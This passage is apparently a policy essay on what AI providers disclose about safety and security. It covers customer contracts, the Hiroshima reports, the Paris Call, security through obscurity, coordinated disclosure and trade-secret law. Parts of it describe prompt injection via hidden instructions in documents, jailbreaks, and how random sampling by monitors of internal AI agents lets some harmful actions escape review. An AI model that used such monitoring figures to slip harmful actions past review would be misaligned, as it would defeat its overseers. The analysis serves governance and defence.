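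These contracts are firmer than safety frameworks in some ways. Anthropic promises background checks for all job candidates, which Google's framework leaves optional. It also specifies passwords of at least 16 characters and a minimum standard of encryption for stored data. Anthropic may change these measures, but not in ways that materially reduce overall security.

### Rights that the law gives to customers

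Article 28 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, applies when one organisation, such as an AI provider, processes personal data for another. Their contract must oblige the provider to supply all the information needed to demonstrate compliance with the article, and to allow audits and inspections. The customer must have a chance to object to new subcontractors, and the provider must delete or return the data when the service ends. A separate article requires the provider to report personal-data breaches to the customer without undue delay. The parties can settle practical details such as dates, but they can't agree to drop these duties.

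The GDPR does not give the customer a general right to see how a model performed in adversarial tests, but some of those tests concern the protection of personal data. One example is testing whether instructions hidden in a document can make an assistant reveal another person's records. A customer could reasonably argue that Article 28 entitles it to evidence on that kind of attack, though not on whether the model will help build a weapon.

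European banks, insurers and other financial firms have stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its regulators rights of access, inspection and audit. The provider must also cooperate when the firm has to run a "threat-led" penetration test, in which specialists imitate real attackers against live systems. These rights depend on the importance of the function, not the risks of the model, so a bank could probably include an AI agent that approves payments in such a test, but probably not the same model if it only drafts advertisements.

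American federal agencies have leverage because they buy so much. In December 2025 the White House budget office told them to obtain at least four things from companies selling them language models: an acceptable-use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. These requirements were meant to enforce an executive order against ideological bias, so they do not mention attack success rates or the protection of weights, although a good system card would include attack success rates. For cloud services, agencies also use FedRAMP, a federal programme in which outside assessors check security controls. Like a SOC 2 report, a FedRAMP assessment mainly covers the service around the model.

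### A hospital's ten questions

Suppose a hospital in the EU wants to buy an AI assistant directly from the provider to summarise patient records and draft letters. The hospital has ten questions.

| Question | Best route | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which subcontractors will handle patient data? | Law | A list, with notice of changes |
| 2. Will you tell us about a breach of that data? | Law | Yes, but a fixed deadline is a matter for negotiation |
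| 3. How do you protect the data, and can we inspect? | Law | Documents first, then an audit at the hospital's expense |
| 4. Will you delete the data when we leave? | Law | Yes, with some exceptions |
| 5. Can we read the full SOC 2 report? | Bargaining power | Usually yes, in confidence |
| 6. What did the last penetration test find? | Bargaining power | A summary |
| 7. How often do attacks succeed against the assistant as we will use it? | Bargaining power | General figures, or permission for the hospital to test it |
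| 8. Will you warn us if a safeguard fails but our data is safe? | Bargaining power | Only if the hospital gets an extra clause |
| 9. Which known attacks still work? | Probably none | A refusal, or a promise that fixes are under way |
| 10. Did anyone advise against releasing this model? | Probably none | A description of the approval process |

The hospital should read the contract's description of the data before asking any of these. Anthropic's standard addendum lists "None" under special categories of personal data, which include health data under the GDPR. OpenAI's addendum states that customers are not meant to transfer sensitive data, though a user may include some unexpectedly. A hospital that plans to send thousands of patient records needs either company to change its wording.

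Question 7 matters most for daily use, and the hospital doesn't have to rely entirely on the provider to answer it. It could ask for permission to hide instructions in a few hundred invented referral letters and see whether the assistant follows them. The hospital would be testing the product it will use, with its own settings and documents.

A large hospital group may get the extra clause in question 8 by making it a condition of purchase, but a small clinic that accepts the standard terms online has little chance of getting it. If the hospital group builds its own assistant on the provider's model, the AI Act also entitles it to information about the model's abilities and limits, though not to answers to questions 9 and 10.

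An American hospital would have fewer legal rights. The health-privacy law HIPAA requires a special contract with a company that handles patient records, and both providers offer one for certain products. But HIPAA gives the hospital no general right to audit, and it allows the provider up to 60 days to report a breach. Anthropic's 48 hours would be much faster.

### The Hiroshima reports

Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they manage AI risks through the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international scheme. The OECD publishes their answers in full. The original questionnaire had 39 questions, including some on red teaming, incident reporting, insider threats and the protection of model weights.

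*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports and surveyed people who work on AI. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and the open-ended questions made them hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information on particular models, and only one concentrated on models. A model's system card would have been a better source for a customer who wanted to know how that model had performed under attack.

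The reports can also give very little detail. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the questions on red teaming and protecting weights only by directing readers to sections of the company's website. This avoids duplication, but Anthropic can change those pages later, so the report is a poor record of what the company said in April 2025. OpenAI answered in prose in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, but its account of testing before release names internal tests, red teaming and outside collaborations without giving any results.

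*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies report on AI risks, points out that a company could file a Hiroshima report without naming any risk it faces. Version 2.0 of the framework, released in May 2026, is better because it has more structured questions, separate ones for companies that develop models, and explicit questions about AI agents and systemic risks. *Unmitigated?* recommends going further and making companies link each safeguard to the risk it addresses. They could use an existing catalogue of controls, such as the 72 subcategories in the US standards agency NIST's voluntary framework for AI risk, so that readers could at least see which items a company had left blank.

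The OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports companies submit. By the end of November 2026 it had published 35 that year, from organisations as different as OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Meta and xAI have never filed one. According to the OECD (2026), Amazon and Mistral were among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to report under version 2.0. Mistral was still missing from the list of published reports at the end of November, and Amazon's latest report dated from October 2025. If a report misses the suggested date of 1 September, the only stated consequence is that it may be too late for the OECD's next analysis.

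### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed it that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

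Companies that develop frontier models promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but they qualify this promise twice, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already chooses its own evaluators could therefore keep doing so.

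Two months before signing the declaration, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). It could probably do so again without breaking the declaration, since it could argue that testing by other evaluators was enough. Britain also signed, but the text gives no government a right to test a model.

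In another, more strongly worded passage, the declaration's signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". This commitment adds little where a law already requires a company to follow those standards, and it has no practical effect where no authority has set or recognised any.

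The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties and assigns nobody to check whether signatories keep their promises. The official Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the official Canadian version does not. A signatory that did nothing would risk criticism and perhaps awkwardness at the next summit. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks a means of enforcement.

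The most useful promise for outsiders is to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. If companies used the same format, readers could compare attack success rates without guessing how many tries each tester made. But the declaration does not define "sensitive" or name anyone to decide, so each company can decide for itself which of its results are sensitive.

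## When does disclosure help attackers?

Under both the Paris Call and SB 53, a provider that withholds information for security reasons has to judge how much that information would help an attacker. Some details would save a thief months of work, while anyone with an ordinary account can easily discover others.

### The case for secrecy

An attacker has to search for a method that works, and inside information shortens the search. Suppose a model's weights take up three terabytes, and an alarm sounds if more than 100 gigabytes leave the servers in a day. A thief who knows the limit can copy 90 gigabytes a day and finish in 34 days. Without knowing it, the thief might copy only 10 gigabytes a day, which would take 300 days and give the security team far longer to notice.

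Other details help in similar ways. A criminal can use a list of the jobs that come with access to the weights to choose whom to bribe or deceive. If a provider suspends accounts after five suspicious requests, an attacker who knows this can stop at four and open another account. The most dangerous detail to disclose is a weakness that the provider has not yet fixed, because attackers no longer have to find it themselves.

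It can be hard to decide whether to disclose security details, as with the monitoring rates that Anthropic publishes for its internal AI agents. If the monitors pick actions at random, someone who takes ten harmful actions has about a 6% chance of avoiding review entirely when the monitors check 25% of actions, and a 98% chance when they check 0.2%. Outsiders need such figures to judge how closely a company watches its own AI, but a dishonest employee could also use them, as could a future model if the report ends up in its training data.

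A provider can also release a withheld detail later, but it cannot take back one that attackers have already read. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny of AI companies, accept that many security details are legitimately confidential.

The argument that disclosure helps attackers applies only to information an attacker could use. It doesn't justify hiding who approved a release or how many incidents a company had last year. It is also a weaker reason to withhold details from a regulator or auditor than from the public, although every extra copy could leak.

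### Spoiled tests

Publishing a test can ruin it even if no attacker reads it. Providers train models partly on text from the web, so a later model may have memorised the questions and answers. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a 200-question test without having seen it, but has memorised the answers to 50 typical questions. It will get those 50 right, along with about 90 of the other 150, and score about 70% instead of 60%.

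The harm depends on what the test measures. Memorised answers to a test of dangerous abilities make a model look more dangerous than it is, which may waste effort but errs on the side of caution. On a jailbreak test, a model that has learned to refuse the published prompts looks safer than it is, and a new prompt may still work. A provider can guard against this by including attacks kept out of training, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to protect their criteria from companies that might tailor models or practices to meet them.

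But secret tests can contain bad questions that nobody outside the company will find. Chouldechova and colleagues could point out the harmless question about dating apps in a set of supposedly harmful prompts only because the set was public. A provider can publish a few sample questions, replace them with new ones, and release the rest when it retires the test. It should still withhold questions that are dangerous in themselves, such as detailed ones about making a pathogen more infectious.

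### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic reply to arguments for secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key, a short piece of information that unlocks the messages, has to remain secret. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put the same idea as "the enemy knows the system".

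An army can quickly replace a stolen key, but if its security depends on a secret design, it has to replace every machine when the design leaks. An open design also lets outsiders look for mistakes. Cryptographers trust RSA, a widely used encryption method, largely because experts have publicly attacked it for decades.

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a provider to keep some secrets, but they should be few and easy to change. Passwords and alarm limits make good secrets because a provider can change them in minutes. Moving a data centre or replacing a major supplier takes much longer. The provider need not publish where its data centres are or who its suppliers are, but its security should still hold if somebody finds out.

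Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. The principle is harder to apply to a model's safeguards, because they have no key. Nobody can yet show that a filter would withstand an attacker who knew exactly how it worked.

### Swire's model

Computer experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, while armies hide their defences. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy adviser, set out to explain when each side is right. He sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

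| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: already widely known | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: weigh the two effects, and choose recipients carefully |

How much disclosure helps attackers depends mainly on how often they can try. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees this will walk around it and can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get only one try, learn little from it, or cannot share what they learn. A defender can recover some of the advantage by digging new pits every night, much as a company changes its passwords.

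Surveillance is an exception. A trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning where it is, so keeping its location secret still helps after repeated attacks. Swire concludes that security alone rarely justifies openness about surveillance methods, though accountability might.

The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) sharply criticized the model in *Re: Security & Obscurity*. Aitel pointed out that people who look for flaws in software usually run their own copy, which they control completely, so they can try as often as they like without touching anyone else's system. Swire thought this supported the model's emphasis on repeated attacks. Aitel also complained that Swire had not defined "effective" secrecy or shown that the claims were testable. That criticism is fair, and the model is more useful for identifying what to consider than for predicting how much secrecy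 will help.

### Models, safeguards and weights

Anyone with an account can attack the safeguards on a public model, see whether the model refuses, change the prompt and try again. Successful attackers can post their methods online. By Swire's reasoning, a provider gains little from hiding that it filters outputs or trains its model to refuse, because attackers will find out anyway. Customers also need to know what protection they are buying.

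Disclosing the filter's exact threshold or weights would help attackers. With the weights, an attacker could run a copy at home and test millions of prompts without paying the provider or risking suspension. Aitel named web applications as one of the few cases in which researchers have to study a program on somebody else's computer, and a model that runs only on its provider's servers is similar. The provider can limit the number of tries and watch for patterns. It loses both advantages if it publishes the filter, and it never has them with an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

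Someone trying to steal a closed model's weights may get only one good chance, and a failed attempt can lead the company to change its defences. Swire gives a similar example of an attack on a power grid, where probing one part does not reveal how the whole system would respond. The location of the weights, the alarm thresholds and the names of staff with access are therefore worth hiding.

The outer defences of the same network face constant attack. Swire's draft cites a US military report of more than 10,000 attacks a month on military computers. Concealing which standard firewall a company uses will not help for long against that many attempts. Secrecy also offers little protection against employees, who already know many of the details, or against a leading state with the patience to discover them. Swire advises defenders to assume that a determined wartime enemy knows about any weakness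 they know about. A provider that claims to keep out state attackers should assume the same.

### Flaws that are hard to fix

Publishing a software flaw often improves security because programmers can usually fix it completely within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that AI research works the same way. They compare how much a publication helps attackers and defenders, which depends on whether each group could use the information and would have discovered it anyway. For defenders, it also depends on whether a good fix exists and how easily it can spread.

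Shevlane and Dafoe are mainly concerned with AI research that helps people exploit society, rather than with flaws inside a model. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The weakness they exploited was that people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of the cases where misuse is a risk. They leave out the wider benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public oversight, so this is not a general case against publication.

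Their questions are also useful for flaws inside models. A jailbreak may exploit something basic about how a model follows instructions, and blocking one wording can leave many others that still work. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, for example, targeted only one technique. But the provider of a hosted model can install a fix for all its users at once. With open weights, the old version stays on other people's computers, and an attacker has no reason to update it.

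Disclosure can help attackers when a flaw has no practical fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix, abandoning the master-key system, was too expensive, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. A provider with a jailbreak it cannot fully block is in a similar position, since attackers can use the published details immediately while the defence may be slow or incomplete.

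How much a disclosure helps attackers also depends on its form. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a method but could not have discovered it. A general description of a jailbreak mostly helps people who can work out the rest, but anybody can copy and paste a working prompt. A provider can therefore help attackers less by describing how an attack worked without printing the prompts.

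### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers use coordinated disclosure to handle dangerous information that people eventually need to know. The person who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the company that can fix it. The company checks the report and prepares a fix while the two sides agree on a publication date. After the fix is out, they publish what went wrong. The finder usually keeps the right to publish if the company does nothing, because otherwise the company could postpone the fix forever.

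AI companies run such programmes too, including bug bounties, but a single jailbreak may work on models from several companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 systems for reporting flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to warn every company must find and complete a separate form for each.

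The forms also differ widely in the information they collect. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the exact version of a model and how the finder accessed it, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Of the forms the researchers compared, only those of Google and CERT, a long-established coordinator of software security reports, include a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or soon will. Companies need this information to know how much time they have to respond.

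When several providers share a flaw, the finder or a coordinator such as CERT should warn them all at about the same time and set one publication date. If one company announces its fix early, attackers will know what to try on the others. The date should be firm, since the slowest provider could otherwise keep everyone's customers uninformed. If no complete fix exists by then, the providers can publish a general description and advice on limiting the damage, but withhold the prompts that exploit the flaw. They should also retest later models, because new training can bring an old weakness back.

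Longpre and colleagues built an open-source tool that could handle part of this. Finders answer as few as six required questions and can send the same report to several developers and coordinators. By default, the tool does not store reports, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that someone could steal. In early trials, security researchers used it to report real flaws, and their comments improved the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. It cannot make a provider act on a report or tell its customers.

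### Evidence from computer security

The best evidence on whether disclosure improves security comes from ordinary software and personal data. Disclosure does seem to make software companies release patches faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security website, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after disclosure. It found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, a 2% daily chance before disclosure would become almost 5% afterwards, and the typical wait would fall from about 34 days to 14.

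Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed. A respected coordinator may therefore put more pressure on a company than an unknown researcher. But a faster patch does not prove that disclosure reduced total harm, since attackers can read the announcement too.

A later study by two security firms, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, examined 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. When somebody published working attack code before a patch existed, criminals got a head start and companies did not treat the flaw as more urgent, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. This does not necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues, who studied the disclosure of flaws in general rather than of working attack code. The later study also left out flaws that nobody exploited,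 so it cannot show how often disclosure is harmless. Together, the two studies support a public deadline for fixing a flaw, but not the early release of working attack code.

#### Breach-notification laws

American states began at different times to require companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data, so researchers could compare states with and without these laws. Using reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

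In an earlier version of the paper, which put the reduction at 5.7%, Romanosky and colleagues divided the period into half-years, giving 800 observations across the states. They controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes over time. They expected the laws to work both by alerting people, who could then freeze their credit or close accounts, and by giving companies a reason to improve security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices.

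The reports came from victims, many of whom do not know how a thief got their data. A notice may also lead people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate.

The effects of breach notification laws seem to depend heavily on their details. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared individual provisions using reports of identity theft since 2000. The study used synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without a law by combining data from other states with similar earlier trends. According to its abstract, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, basic notification requirements had small effects, while requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that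 also covered low-risk breaches increased reports by 4%. This may be because people stop paying attention when they get too many notices, though some of the increase could also come from people reporting a larger share of thefts.

*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) reports no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed breach notification laws, and no fall in the misuse of stolen data over the longer term. It suggests that inconsistent standards and poor communication with the public may be to blame. Breach counts are hard to interpret because companies start reporting incidents that they previously kept quiet, which is why Romanosky and colleagues avoided using them. But increased reporting does not obviously explain why misuse did not fall either, so the benefits of these laws remain uncertain and are probably modest.

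#### What carries over to AI

The patching studies are the more useful guide for hosted models, because a provider can respond to publicity by changing its filters for every user. But deadlines that speed up patching of ordinary software may not speed up fixes for jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks may have no known fix.

The breach laws carry over best to incidents where the people notified can act. If a thief steals a hospital's API key, the hospital can cancel the key and check its records. The public can do very little when a criminal steals a model's weights, so notifying them would work mainly by embarrassing the provider into better security. A regulator or another provider could do more with an early, confidential report. Kesari's result on regulators supports giving them such a report, although it concerns identity theft, which is a very different harm.

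Lawmakers should also expect reported AI incidents to rise after a reporting law takes effect, even if security is improving. From 2027, California's yearly summaries will be easier to interpret if they separate incidents by severity and by how the provider discovered them. Otherwise, a company that monitors its models well could look worse than one that misses incidents.

### What to publish, delay or restrict

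The table applies this reasoning to eleven kinds of information. "Restrict" means keeping something from the public, not from every evaluator or regulator.

| Information | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General types of safeguard | Publish | Attackers can discover them by using the model |
| Attack success rates, with the number of tries | Publish | They show the strength of a safeguard without giving a method |
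| The kinds of attacker that security should stop | Publish | Customers can judge the goal without seeing the defences |
| Who can approve or stop a release | Publish | Job titles and committee powers are enough, and give attackers little help |
| A jailbreak that affects one hosted model | Delay until the fix or an agreed deadline | Publicity encourages a fix, but working prompts may need to stay private |
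| A flaw shared by several models | Delay until a common date | An early announcement would expose the slower providers |
| The technical causes of a security breach | Delay until the provider has contained it | Affected customers need a warning sooner |
| Questions from a retired test | Delay until retirement | Outsiders can check their quality, but dangerous questions should stay private |
| Questions from a test still in use | Restrict | Later models could memorise them |
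| Exact filter thresholds and filter weights | Restrict | Attackers could practise without the provider noticing |
| Alarm limits, the location of weights and names of staff with access | Restrict | A thief may have only one good chance, and these details improve it |

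## When does disclosure harm a provider's business, and does the law protect it?

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Competition can justify far more secrecy than safety can, because almost anything a company knows might interest a rival.

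### Copying by rivals

xAI has made this argument in court. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires providers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The company said its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later told the court that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing and training models like its own, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports.

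A company may spend months learning which data improve a model, and a rival told which data those are could skip that work. But most safety results reveal much less about training than a list of data sources would. A rival that learns a safeguard failed in 2% of attacks still doesn't know how to build it. Even a data summary can stay general. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that a company could say it filters its datasets without revealing the rule it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their data summaries, though they also have valuable training methods to protect.

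This reply is weaker when the safety work is commercially valuable. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) imagines a provider that invents a very efficient way of testing models, which a competitor could reproduce once it knew the basic idea. Even a short description might reveal the method. A filter that stops jailbreaks without blocking harmless requests could be just as valuable, since customers dislike needless refusals. The provider could publish how well the filter works and keep its design confidential, but outsiders would have to trust the test.

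Disclosure could also help foreign competitors, who could read what American providers publish without publishing anything themselves. Congress dealt with a similar concern in 1978, when it opened pesticide companies' health and safety data to outsiders. Regulators could not give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the consent of the company that submitted it (Supreme Court, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, 1984).

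That restriction can work for files an agency releases on request, but not for a page on the open web. A publication duty can at least cover foreign companies that sell in the same market. AB 2013 applies to any generative AI system publicly available to Californians, and the EU's AI Act applies to providers in the EU market wherever they are based. A Chinese company that sells only in China is covered by neither law. That gap is a serious objection to publishing training methods, but a failure rate or a count of incidents would help such a company very little.

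### The penalty for candour

A provider that publishes its failures can look less safe than one that says nothing. OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out over the Hugging Face attack reflects a similar worry.

Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the exact middle of their transparency index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. They also do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects about which companies disclose least.

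Requiring every provider to disclose would remove much of the penalty, since no company could look better by staying silent. But providers would also have to report how thoroughly they looked for incidents. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents, and one detects 80 of them while the other detects 20. If they published only the number they detected, the company with better monitoring would appear to have had four times as many.

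### Lawsuits and investors

Published failures can also become evidence in court or deter investors. The potential harm is large because AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major share offerings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

Concern about how investors will react is a poor reason for secrecy. If publishing a safety failure would lower the share price, people who buy shares without knowing about the failure are paying too much. A company that hides a material risk from investors may also face a lawsuit.

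The concern about other lawsuits is more reasonable, because a frank account of an incident that harmed nobody could help somebody sue over a later one, even if all providers had to disclose. But silence can also lead to lawsuits. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on an alleged gap between the incidents the company disclosed publicly and those it reported to investigators. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of disclosing by barring courts from treating a required incident report as an admission of fault, while still letting claimants prove the underlying facts.

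### Less testing and fixed costs

If companies had to publish every result, they might run fewer tests. Suppose each test has an independent 10% chance of producing an embarrassing result. A company that runs 20 tests has an 88% chance of at least one such result, compared with 41% for a company that runs five. Charnock and colleagues raised a similar concern that companies might avoid looking closely at their internal use of AI.

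Lawmakers can partly solve this by requiring a minimum set of tests, so that a company cannot improve its record by skipping them. But no list will include every test that researchers use to look for unknown problems. A company could send the results of unlisted tests to a regulator in confidence and publish only those that reveal a serious risk, though fear of the regulator could still discourage some tests.

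Small providers face a different problem because the cost of lawyers and paperwork doesn't fall in proportion to revenue. If compliance costs $1 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.2% for one that earns $500 million. SB 53 addresses this by placing most of its duties on companies that earn more than $500 million. Hattingh lists exceptions to AB 2013 for certain security, aviation and defence systems, but none for small companies.

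This argument is weak for the largest providers. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that the companies SB 53 covers "are basically already doing these things", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). A size threshold leaves a gap if a small company trains a dangerous model, but SB 53 narrows it by requiring basic release reports and incident reports from companies of any size that cross its computing threshold.

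### What trade-secret law protects

Information is a trade secret only if the company keeps it secret, for example through access controls and confidentiality agreements, and the information has commercial value because competitors do not know it. Hattingh notes that almost any kind of information can qualify, including system prompts, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular ability could be a trade secret. Companies in other industries have claimed protection for cigarette ingredients, fracking chemicals and staff diversity figures.

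The law does not protect a fact merely because it is embarrassing. If customers leave after learning that a safeguard failed, the company loses money because those customers know more about the product, not because a rival has copied anything. An attack success rate therefore has a weak claim to trade secret protection, though the method that produced it may have a strong one.

The protection is also fragile. A company loses its property right if it tells the secret to people who have no duty to keep it, as the Supreme Court explained in *Monsanto*. Competitors may discover the secret through their own research. A company that accuses a rival of stealing a secret has to show more than that the rival hired its former employees. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential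 information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

These limits help explain why providers are cautious even with people who sign confidentiality agreements. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that outside evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. A court may be able to award damages after a leak, but the competitor would still have the information.

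A company that has to publish a safety document can also claim trade secrecy too broadly. It has a strong incentive to redact any passage that might be a trade secret, since a court may never review the claim. Hattingh, writing about draft state laws shortly before SB 53 passed, proposed two remedies. The first would bar providers from using trade secrecy to redact information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or how the provider manages it. The second would give the state an explicit procedure for challenging redactions. American rules on hazardous chemicals already have such a procedure, and members of the public can petition for a challenge.

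The second proposal would mostly catch false claims. The first would sometimes force a company to publish a genuine secret, which could lead to a constitutional challenge.

### When forced disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. The chemical company Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell its pesticides. Monsanto objected when Congress allowed the agency to disclose much of this data and use it in considering competitors' applications.

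The Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it submitted the data. The answer depended on the date:

- **Before 22 October 1972:** The law made no express promise of confidentiality, so disclosure would not take Monsanto's property.
- **From then until 30 September 1978:** The law explicitly protected data that companies marked as trade secrets. Disclosing those data could be a taking if Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation.
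- **From 1 October 1978:** Monsanto knew that the agency could disclose the data and submitted them anyway in order to sell its products. Disclosure on those terms would not be a taking.

The Court said Monsanto could seek compensation for any taking, so the lower court had been wrong to block the disclosures. A government that promises secrecy and then changes its mind may therefore have to pay compensation, but it won't necessarily have to keep the information secret. Hattingh overstates the result by describing the Court as striking down part of the pesticide law.

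Later courts have disagreed about when a company may expect secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a state law that would have let officials publish the ingredients in tobacco companies' products. The court found that American law had traditionally let the companies keep such information secret, even though nobody had explicitly promised them confidentiality.

In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, took a narrower view of companies' rights. According to FindLaw, it upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report price information and lets the state publish trade secrets when this is in the public interest. PhRMA (2026), the drug industry trade group that lost the case, says in its petition to the Supreme Court that the ruling leaves drug companies unable to bring a takings claim at all. AI companies could argue that the ruling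 doesn't cover them, since their industry was hardly regulated when they built their earlier models.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether to hear the case. In June 2026 it asked the federal government for its views, and legal experts said a ruling could reach well beyond drug companies, according to Scherer (2026), in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*.

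xAI's property claim against AB 2013 has one real strength. The law covers models released since January 2022, long before California passed it, so xAI cannot avoid the duty by changing how it trains future models. The legal think tank LawAI notes that this could help the company. But xAI still has to show that a high-level summary would reveal an actual trade secret. It also argues that the law amounts to outright seizure of its property, and Hattingh knows of no company that has ever won such a claim over a trade secret.

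SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are safer from property claims because they let companies redact trade secrets. But Hattingh warns that companies may come to rely on this exemption, and then argue that a stricter law upsets a reasonable expectation. *Monsanto* suggests that a legislature can avoid this by saying clearly that the exemption may become narrower, and by applying any new rule only to models released after it takes effect.

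### Limits on forced speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. How strictly a court reviews a disclosure requirement depends on what the company must say.

| Required speech | What the state must usually show |
|---|---|
| Purely factual and uncontroversial information about commerce | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
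| Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Non-commercial speech, such as political opinion | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and four other kinds of content, and what they did about such content. The state called this a transparency measure. The court asked "transparency into what?" and found that the reporting requirements likely failed strict scrutiny, the most demanding First Amendment test.

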